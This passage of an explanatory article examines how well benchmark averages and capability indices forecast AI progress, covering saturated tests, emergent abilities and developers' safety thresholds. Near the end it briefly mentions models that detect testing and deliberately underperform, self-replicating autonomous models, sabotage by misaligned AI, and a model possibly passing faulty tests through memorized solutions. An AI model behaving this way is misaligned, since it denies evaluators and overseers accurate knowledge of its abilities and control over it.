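| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Little |

On the four benchmarks with little change, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is lenient, because a curve far above every model would also be off by only two points, and at 96%, twice the intended share of models would be above the curve. Across all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute.

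Zhang and colleagues' own tests cover models from a longer period. On every benchmark except MATH, the older curves still lay above the best scores, even for models released up to a year after the last period. This suggests that newer methods had not raised the limit much, though it again can't show whether the curves were too high.

Post-training helps most on IFEval and MATH, the two benchmarks whose curves moved. Base models score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on these two. The relationship between pretraining compute and scores is therefore less stable for abilities that developers can improve with little further training, and an average that includes such abilities will rise over time even at fixed pretraining compute.

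The results differ when models are compared by parameter count. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated reachable score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. These figures do not hold training compute constant, because developers can train a small model on much more text than before.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to principal components. The first three explained about 95% of the variation across the six benchmarks. The first clearly rose with compute, while the curves for the other two were almost flat. Since the first component is close to an average, this helps explain why averages follow compute better than most single scores do.

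### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

An ordinary average requires every model to take the same tests. This becomes impractical over several years, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once they are too easy, and weak models score near zero on the new ones. Combined indices solve this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The usual formula is the one from educational testing that Xie and colleagues apply to single questions, with whole benchmarks in their place:

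score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

Here A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and k is the steepness. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one a difficulty of 150, both with k = 0.1:

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Mean of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 130 | 73% | Not tested | 73% |
| Y | 140 | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
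| Z | 150 | Not tested | 50% | 50% |

The plain mean ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. The index can rank them correctly because model Y was tested on both benchmarks, and its scores show how much harder the second one is. In practice, estimating the difficulties well requires many such overlaps.

The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, because adding the same number to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The index can combine very different results into one score. At medium effort, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of a mathematics competition but 19% on the much harder FrontierMath, and Epoch AI puts it at 142.

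According to Epoch AI, the highest index value has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year, but it covers a mostly earlier period, from March 2023 to February 2025. The list extends into August 2026, and its highest value is 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Three other models are within 1.5 points of it, so the order of these four is uncertain.

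The same uncertainty affects claims about how long a model led. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls GPT-4's time at the top a record. By the listed values, GPT-4 led for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 by 0.3 points, a small margin given that GPT-4's own interval is more than nine points wide.

Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At the long-run trend of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so the trend isn't a reliable way to convert one gap into the other.

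These trends are plotted against release date, not training compute. They combine the effects of larger training runs, better methods and longer reasoning, so a straight line in the index doesn't show that scores rise smoothly with compute. Whether the line is straight also depends on the index's formula, because equal steps in the index are equal steps in log-odds, not in percentage points.

Summarising each model with one index number also works poorly for specialised models, whose abilities don't fit on a single dimension. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder solves 48% of HumanEval's programming problems and the smallest LLaMA solves 13%. Yet DeepSeek Coder has the lower index value, 89 compared with 96, though the intervals overlap. The programming score is a better guide for someone choosing a model to write code.

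## Forecasts made in advance, and what happened when the benchmarks filled up

A forecaster who publishes a prediction before the new model exists can't adjust the formula or the task list to fit the result. Of the forecasts below, the one based on compute was largely accurate, while most forecasts of the best score by a given date were too low.

### Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, December 2020) extrapolated the scores of the eight GPT-3 models to models using many orders of magnitude more compute. The benchmarks fell into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden adjusted the scores for chance and gave each category equal weight in the average.

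The shape of the trend depended on how the benchmarks were weighted. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, compared with about 4.5 in a typical category, so a plain average over benchmarks bent sharply upward at the largest models. Weighting each category equally made the bend much milder.

Finnveden plotted the scores against loss instead of model size. The small models had trained on far more text than the scaling laws of the time called for, so they were unusually good for their size, and a line fitted against size would have been too flat. Finnveden then used Kaplan's scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to reach each loss.

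Finnveden fitted straight lines and sigmoids to the categories and concluded that near-maximum scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and that five or six would probably be enough. Better methods might reduce the compute needed by about one order of magnitude, after allowing for bottlenecks such as a shortage of text.

Finnveden later added newer models to the plots. In 2023, GPT-4's average score was right on the trend, if an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training compute is correct. GPT-4 did better than predicted on grade-school science questions, worse on two tests of reading and commonsense reasoning, and about as predicted on HellaSwag, so the forecast for the average was more accurate than most of the forecasts for individual benchmarks.

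This is encouraging but not a strict test of the 2020 curves. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and three of the four scores missed their curves. Finnveden had also refitted the curves to include PaLM and replaced Kaplan's scaling law with Chinchilla's, which predicts faster progress from the same scores. GPT-4 was trained with better methods, so it should have beaten a trend based on compute alone, and Finnveden thought it might have fallen slightly short of that expectation.

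### The MMLU questions in Steinhardt's contest

In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any system would reach on MMLU and three other benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2023) scored the second round in *AI forecasting two years in*.

| Date of outcome | Forecast made in | Hypermind's forecast | Best MMLU score | Miss |
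|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| June 2023 | July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 points too low |

The first outcome was outside the forecasters' 90% interval, and the second was far outside their predicted range. The second miss looks even larger in terms of errors. The forecast implied that the best system would get 27.5% of the questions wrong, and GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong, about half as many.

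Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution participants could enter, which may have made some of them look overconfident. The forecast was also too cautious. Steinhardt had pointed out in July 2022 that combining the strengths of two existing models, Chinchilla and Google's Minerva, would already give 74.2%.

Other forecasters did better on the same question. The 2023 outcome was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did. In a separate tournament, forecasters with strong general track records predicted the best MMLU score for 2024. They gave it only a 5% chance of exceeding a certain figure, but by August 2023 the Metaculus crowd put that chance at 50%.

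A deadline also makes a forecast's accuracy depend on when developers publish their results. One participant recused themselves from the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. The first-round forecast for the MATH competition problems was 12.7%. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the deadline. If Google had announced Minerva a day later, the forecast would have been too high instead of far too low.

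### From a compute curve to a date

A curve of score against compute can be accurate and still give a poor forecast for a particular date, because the forecaster also has to predict how compute will grow and how efficiently developers will use it. If both improve at a steady rate, then

x(t) = x₀ + (g + e) × t

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, meaning the compute that today's methods would need for the same result. Actual training compute grows by g orders of magnitude per year, efficiency improves by e orders of magnitude per year, and t is the time in years.

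Suppose a benchmark average stands at 27% and follows a sigmoid with k = 1, which the forecaster knows exactly. If training compute doubles every nine months, it grows 16-fold in three years and the average reaches 55%. If efficiency also improves, the average reaches 69% at a rate of tenfold every five years, or 80% at a hundredfold. Neither rate would have surprised Finnveden in 2020, so even with a perfect curve, uncertainty about efficiency alone would have left a range of 11 points.

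Post-training, the training a model gets after learning to predict text, makes forecasts more uncertain. Steinhardt estimated that about 11 points of an 18-point gain on MATH between 2022 and 2023 came from a larger model, more data and a better balance between model size and data. In the same estimate, fine-tuning on the model's own step-by-step solutions added about eight points, and having less mathematical training text took away one. On a plot of scores against pretraining compute, the eight points would look like an unexplained departure from the trend.

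The software around a model can matter even more. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent, which let a model run commands and edit files, solved about 33% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best public agent using the same model, and therefore the same training compute, solved 62.2%.

Reasoning at run time has a similar effect. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to get the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests. It generated almost four times as much text as the median model. According to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), the model is competitive only at its high-effort setting.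 A model with more than one effort setting has several scores for the same training compute, so a forecaster has to specify which one is being predicted.

### A method that predicts by date

Another approach is to plot scores against release date, so that the trend includes all these influences without separating them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared this approach with forecasts from compute. They were interested in the best models available at each date, whose developers often don't publish training compute.

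Their preferred method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models over time. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, and work like chess ratings. The second step uses a sigmoid to convert the rating into a benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(a × rating + b)

Here σ is the standard sigmoid and the other letters are fitted numbers. The sigmoid fit uses all the models, not just the best ones, because a given rating should correspond to about the same score in either group.

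To test six variants, they divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted the curves to the earlier groups and predicted the next group. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors for the best models on six benchmarks, including BIG-bench Hard and MMLU-Pro.

| Intermediate step | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
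| First principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release dates gave better forecasts than compute did only when the forecast used an intermediate step. Across all 38 models, rather than just the best, compute alone predicted scores better, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release dates. This makes sense because developers release weak and strong models at the same time. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for the real forecasts because nearly all leading models have a rating. They also warn that some test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

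They then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the expert baseline is 1. For the "simple agent" forecasts they assumed their own basic software, and for the "best agent" forecasts they used the highest published scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores at the end of 2025.

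| Benchmark | Simple agent, forecast | Best agent, forecast | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13 |

The best-agent forecast was six points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The RE-Bench comparison is less fair, because the forecast assumed little effort to get the most out of the models and the actual score covers only five of the seven tasks. The forecast date for agents to reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench was about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents passed that score around a year earlier than forecast, but within the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had said that their forecasts might be too conservative because they ignored the new reasoning models.

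The method also predicted that the best agent would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in about March 2026. investingLive's *Anthropic just built the best AI model in the world* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. The forecast was very close for one made more than a year ahead, but progress in between was not smooth. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 80.8%, no higher than the best model at the end of 2025.

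People forecasting the same year made similar mistakes. Epoch AI analyses a survey of 421 people, whose median forecasts were 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench. The median forecast was nearly right for FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) and too low for OSWorld, a test of computer use (60% against 72.6%). Across these four benchmarks, the mean absolute error was 10.1 points, while the average forecast was 62.5%, 6.6 points below the actual average of 69.1%. Averaging cancelled only about a third of the error because most of the forecasts were too low.

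Some forecasts for 2026 have also proved too low. In January, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too conservative.

### Saturated benchmarks

Flaws in the test partly explain the slow progress on SWE-bench Verified in late 2025, when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop relying on the benchmark. OpenAI checked the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

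Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The highest possible score would be about 84% if no model could pass a faulty test, so Mythos Preview must have passed well over half of the faulty ones. It may have memorized the published solutions or guessed what the tests required. Or OpenAI's reviewers may have counted some tests as faulty that a good solution can pass. Epoch AI cites lower estimates of the error rate, between 5% and 10%.

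As on MMLU, an uncertain ceiling makes it hard to measure progress near the top. Let S be the score and M the highest reachable score. Going from 80.8% to 93.9% is a gain of 1.3 on the log-odds scale, ln(S / (M − S)), if M is 100%, and 2.7 if M is 95%. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted the same two scores into the length of task a model can complete half the time, and got an increase from 6 to 34 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the results "could really be anything".

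Scores on MMLU and BIG-bench Hard approached the maximum earlier. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic reported scores just above 90% on these benchmarks, which on MMLU is close to the limit set by errors in the answer key. At that level, a difference of a few points between two models may be due to flawed questions or the wording of the prompt.

MMLU's successor, MMLU-Pro, has harder questions with up to ten options, which lowers the score expected from random guessing from 25% to about 10%. The best models scored close to 90% on it by the end of 2025. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which Google DeepMind released in February 2025, replaces each task in BIG-bench Hard with a harder one. At its release, the best ordinary model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model averaged 44.8%.

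The averages for BIG-Bench Extra Hard are not comparable with the older ones, partly because the tasks are harder and partly because the averages are harmonic means, which a few low scores pull down sharply. Suppose a model scores 80% on 19 tasks and 1% on the twentieth. The ordinary mean is 76% and the harmonic mean is 16%. If the last score then jumps to 80%, the ordinary mean rises by four points and the harmonic mean by 64. Scattered thresholds therefore don't make a harmonic mean smooth as they do an ordinary one.

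### What a new test does to the trend

Replacing a test can change the apparent speed of progress even if models improve at a constant rate. Suppose that the log-odds of a right answer rise by 1 every year on both an old test and a harder new one:

| Year | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |

Progress seems to be slowing to a stop on the old test, with yearly gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points, and speeding up on the new one, with gains of 7, 15, 23 and 23. A forecaster who extended either column in a straight line would be badly wrong. Capability indices avoid this problem by using models tested on both to put the scores on one scale.

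The programming benchmarks show the same effect. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but by 24 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro (77.8% against 53.4%), according to investingLive. In log-odds, the gaps are 1.3 and 1.1. The lead looks much larger on SWE-bench Pro mainly because neither model is near the maximum score.

The choice of questions can also exaggerate later gains. Finnveden points out that many benchmarks include only questions that an existing model got wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and a new test includes only the questions it missed. That model scores zero on the test, but an equally good model with independent errors would score about 50%. On a plot, the difference would look like progress.

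A replacement benchmark can also have faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken in SWE-bench Pro, the test OpenAI had recommended a few months earlier. A trend can also shift when the testing software changes under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its agent software in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so part of any rise at that point may come from the upgrade.

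### The Remote Labor Index

Some newer averages start near zero and rise very quickly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The score is the share of projects that pass.

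| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of the model. Between the first two results, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.17%, or ten projects out of 240, compared with six for Manus. That difference is small enough to be chance. Nobody could have fitted a useful curve to those two scores, so a forecaster would have had little warning of the rise that followed.

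Partial credit might have given some, because each project counts only as accepted or rejected. The rise also looks steadier in log-odds. The best score rose more than three times as fast per month after the July results as before them in percentage points, but at a similar rate in log-odds.

The index shows that an average over varied, realistic projects can rise from its floor within about a year. It doesn't show how much of the rise came from training compute, because the July tests also introduced better agent software. A second agent now acted as a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for correction. Agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and tools for operating a computer. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project because its tokens cost more, while the other models had a limit of $50.

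The models tested together in July are somewhat easier to compare. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, so Fable 5's score wasn't due to the new software alone. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22. The higher spending limit could still explain part of its lead. Rerunning the October 2025 models with the new software and the same budget would show how much of the rise came from the models.

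A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

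## What a smooth average says about one particular ability

Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2022 that a model's general performance improves predictably with scale, while specific abilities can appear abruptly. They compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Predicting a model's average score therefore doesn't show that the abilities that matter are predictable too.

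They use "general performance" to mean loss on a broad range of text, and the tendency of benchmark scores to improve, on average, as that loss falls. A single task can depart from this trend because it accounts for a tiny share of what a model predicts. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1 when a model learns arithmetic. The overall loss then falls by only 0.0003. Under Kaplan's power law, a tenfold increase in compute lowers a loss of 2 by about 0.2, roughly 700 times as much.

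One example is a series of Google models that write computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. It had risen very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

The weather comparison explains why averages are steadier, but it is misleading in one respect. Warm and cold days cancel out over a season, whereas an ability that appears unexpectedly at some model size usually remains in larger models.

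### Why predictability encourages investment

Ganguli and colleagues argue that smooth scaling makes large models a safer investment. A developer can calculate the cost of reaching a certain loss and compare it with the model's expected value. Nobody can predict which search queries or applications will benefit, but a company that sells a general-purpose model earns money from all of them, so its revenue depends on something like an average. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, announcements of similarly sized models spiked, coming from developers in several countries.

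Unexpected abilities make safe deployment harder. If an ability appears only in the largest model, experiments on smaller ones can't reveal it, and the developer may release the model without knowing it has the ability.

An average benchmark score can be a good guide to a training budget because revenue adds up across tasks, so good results on some tasks make up for poor results on others. But the same average can be a poor guide to safety, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous if it translates proverbs badly.

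### The case for relying on averages

Besides helping with budgets, averages show roughly when models will be stronger overall. GPT-4's average, for example, was on Finnveden's trend, although three of its four individual scores were off their curves. Comparisons of released models suggest that a common factor influences most scores. If so, a rising average also makes progress on a particular ability more likely.

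An average can provide a base rate for abilities that nobody has tested. Suppose a benchmark has 200 abrupt tasks on which guessing scores zero, and the next tenfold increase in compute will raise the average from 50% to 60%. Models now fail 100 tasks and will then fail 80, so each task they now fail has a 20% chance of being solved. If five hazardous abilities behave like five tasks drawn at random from those 100, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about two in three. A developer would have good reason to prepare for a new hazard even without knowing which one to expect.

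The weak point is the assumption of a random draw. If developers filter text about weapons out of the training data, models may acquire some hazardous abilities later than the average suggests. They may acquire others earlier because those abilities depend on skills that developers work hard to improve, such as programming, which is also useful for cyberattacks.

### One task in 200

The strongest argument against relying on the average is that a large change in one ability barely moves it. If one of the 200 tasks tests a hazardous ability and its score jumps from 0% to 100%, the average rises by 100/200 = 0.5 points. On a benchmark that gains ten points with every tenfold increase in compute, training with 12% more compute would raise the average by the same amount.

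Noise would also hide the jump. If each task's score has an independent error of 15 points, the difference between two models' averages has a typical error of 1.5 points, three times the change the jump makes to the average. On the task itself, the change is 100 points and the typical error is only 21, so anyone who looked at the individual scores would notice it.

However, they would notice it only after the new model existed, because until then the score was zero and there was no trend to extend. This is common, since about a third of the BIG-bench tasks jumped in Wei's classification. If no benchmark includes the ability, its appearance doesn't change the average at all.

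### Abilities that nobody measures

Ganguli and colleagues' thesis includes tasks that ordinary benchmarks leave out. To illustrate the problem these tasks pose, they tested one of them, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They gave models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and compared the predictions with those of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm.

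The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. It was also biased. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use language models for this purpose, and chose the example because the potential for harm is obvious.

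Accuracy rose with model size in this experiment, so the result is better evidence that an ability was overlooked than that it appeared abruptly. Toxic language also increased smoothly with size in the toxicity tests. A developer could have extrapolated either trend to larger models, but only after deciding to measure it. Even if performance on every task changed smoothly, developers could still miss abilities they hadn't thought to measure, because an average gives no information about tasks outside it unless they are related to the tasks it includes.

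Users can also discover abilities that a model's developer did not have in mind. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any subject. A test of role-playing alone would have missed most of what players could get the model to do.

### How the choice of tasks shapes the curve

Benchmark designers and researchers often drop tasks that every model fails or every model passes, since such tasks don't help to compare models. Ye and colleagues, for example, filtered out tasks that were too hard for the models they checked, as did Gadre and colleagues. The remaining tasks are those on which scores currently change with scale.

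This can strongly affect the average. Suppose, for example, that 300 abrupt tasks have thresholds spread evenly on a log scale from 10¹⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP, and that guessing scores zero. The designers have models trained with 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The smallest model passes 75 tasks and the largest fails 150, so the designers drop both groups and keep the remaining 75.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Average over all 300 tasks | Average over the 75 kept tasks |
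|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 25% | 0% |
| 10²² | 33% | 33% |
| 10²³ | 42% | 67% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 100% |
| 10²⁵ | 58% | 100% |

Selection makes progress look four times as fast as it is. Progress then appears to stop, because the next tenfold increase in compute lets models solve 25 more tasks, none of which is in the benchmark. If the designers then replaced the benchmark with one selected the same way, its average would also climb quickly from zero to the maximum, even though models had been solving new tasks at a constant rate.

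For safety, the tasks that every model fails are the most important ones to keep. Any task that requires an ability no current model has will be among them, but a designer who wants a sensitive average has good reason to remove it. A developer could avoid this conflict by leaving these tasks out of the average but running them on each new model.

### What international assessments conclude

Official reports now routinely distinguish between average scores and single abilities. In the 2024 interim report chaired by Bengio, the experts made this distinction and warned that new abilities, including harmful ones, may emerge unexpectedly. Some abilities get worse with scale. For example, when asked to complete a common phrase with an unusual ending, larger models were more likely to give the familiar one.

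The experts also cited MMLU as an example of consistent improvement with scale. MMLU was a poor example because its average score jumped. The average score on a broad benchmark can be hard to predict, just as the score on a single task can.

The newest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keeps the distinction: "Specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily." In 2024, the experts said it was unclear whether anyone could reliably predict specific abilities far in advance. The 2026 edition states more firmly that researchers can't reliably predict when such abilities will emerge, and that it is still uncertain whether new methods will change this.

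Both editions use the addition of large numbers as an example. In the 2024 version, models above a certain size could do it when the prompt asked them to work step by step. In the 2026 version, the jump came from the step-by-step prompt rather than from scale. Users can discover an ability this way in a model that already exists, and even a smooth curve of scores against training compute could not have predicted it.

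The 2026 edition also describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning they vary widely between tasks, and concludes that a single metric can't easily capture them. For example, leading models score above 90% on MMLU, but simple errors can still derail them during projects with many steps. The edition extrapolates the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, which has doubled about every seven months, but notes that projections for other fields are scarce.

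According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), new models suddenly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. This count is more relevant to security than a benchmark score, but it doesn't prove that the underlying skill jumped. A modest improvement in skill could have the same effect if it made the models reliable enough for wide use.

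Governments may have little time to respond to such changes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, written for the United Nations, warns that it may be too late to act by the time policymakers have the clear evidence they need. The Singapore report's priorities include harder tests of cyberattack skills and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities.

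### How developers' safety frameworks use specific abilities

Several developers have published frameworks that name specific abilities instead of setting a limit on a general score. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, such frameworks have served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

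*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes two other examples. Google's framework of May 2024 described a level of autonomy at which a model could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. Amazon's framework covers models that could automate AI research and so speed up the development of other dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four "capability thresholds". These are levels of ability, not amounts of training compute:

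| Area | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use them |
| New chemical and biological weapons | replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | plausibly use its access and autonomy to make a later catastrophe much more likely |
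| Automated research | replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress |

An average over general benchmarks could not settle any of the first three. To judge the first, for example, evaluators need to know how much the model helps people with only basic training. A model might answer biology exam questions very well and still give little practical help, or the reverse.

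The fourth threshold does use a general measure, "aggregate capabilities". Anthropic would consider AI progress dramatically faster if these improved at twice both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate previously sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If a normal year's progress amounts to a ninefold increase in effective compute, twice the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

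An aggregate makes sense here because the danger is the speed of AI progress as a whole. It can't show what caused the acceleration, so the policy also requires that automation could plausibly have caused much of it. An average in percentage points can seem to speed up merely because a harder test has replaced an old one. Effective compute, the measure in Anthropic's example, doesn't have this problem, though it is harder to estimate.

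General capability also helps determine when Anthropic publishes new assessments. Besides its regular reports every three to six months, it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. This is sensible because a general measure can indicate that a model needs new tests, which can then show which abilities it has.

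Whether testing every six months is often enough depends on how steeply an ability rises. The 2026 international report estimates that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and that efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. Together, that is a 10- to 30-fold annual increase in effective compute. An ability that follows a steep sigmoid (k = 10) rises from 1% to 99% while compute grows about eightfold, which would take roughly seven to eleven months at those rates. Tests every six months would catch it partway up if models improved continuously. But developers improve their models in steps, so a single new model could make the whole rise at once.

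Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned AI that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". In the policy, Anthropic also admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

Direct tests can also give the wrong result. A model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately perform below its ability, so the Singapore report calls for evaluations that still work in that case. Even with good access, evaluators can disagree about the result. The evaluation group METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early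 warning threshold.
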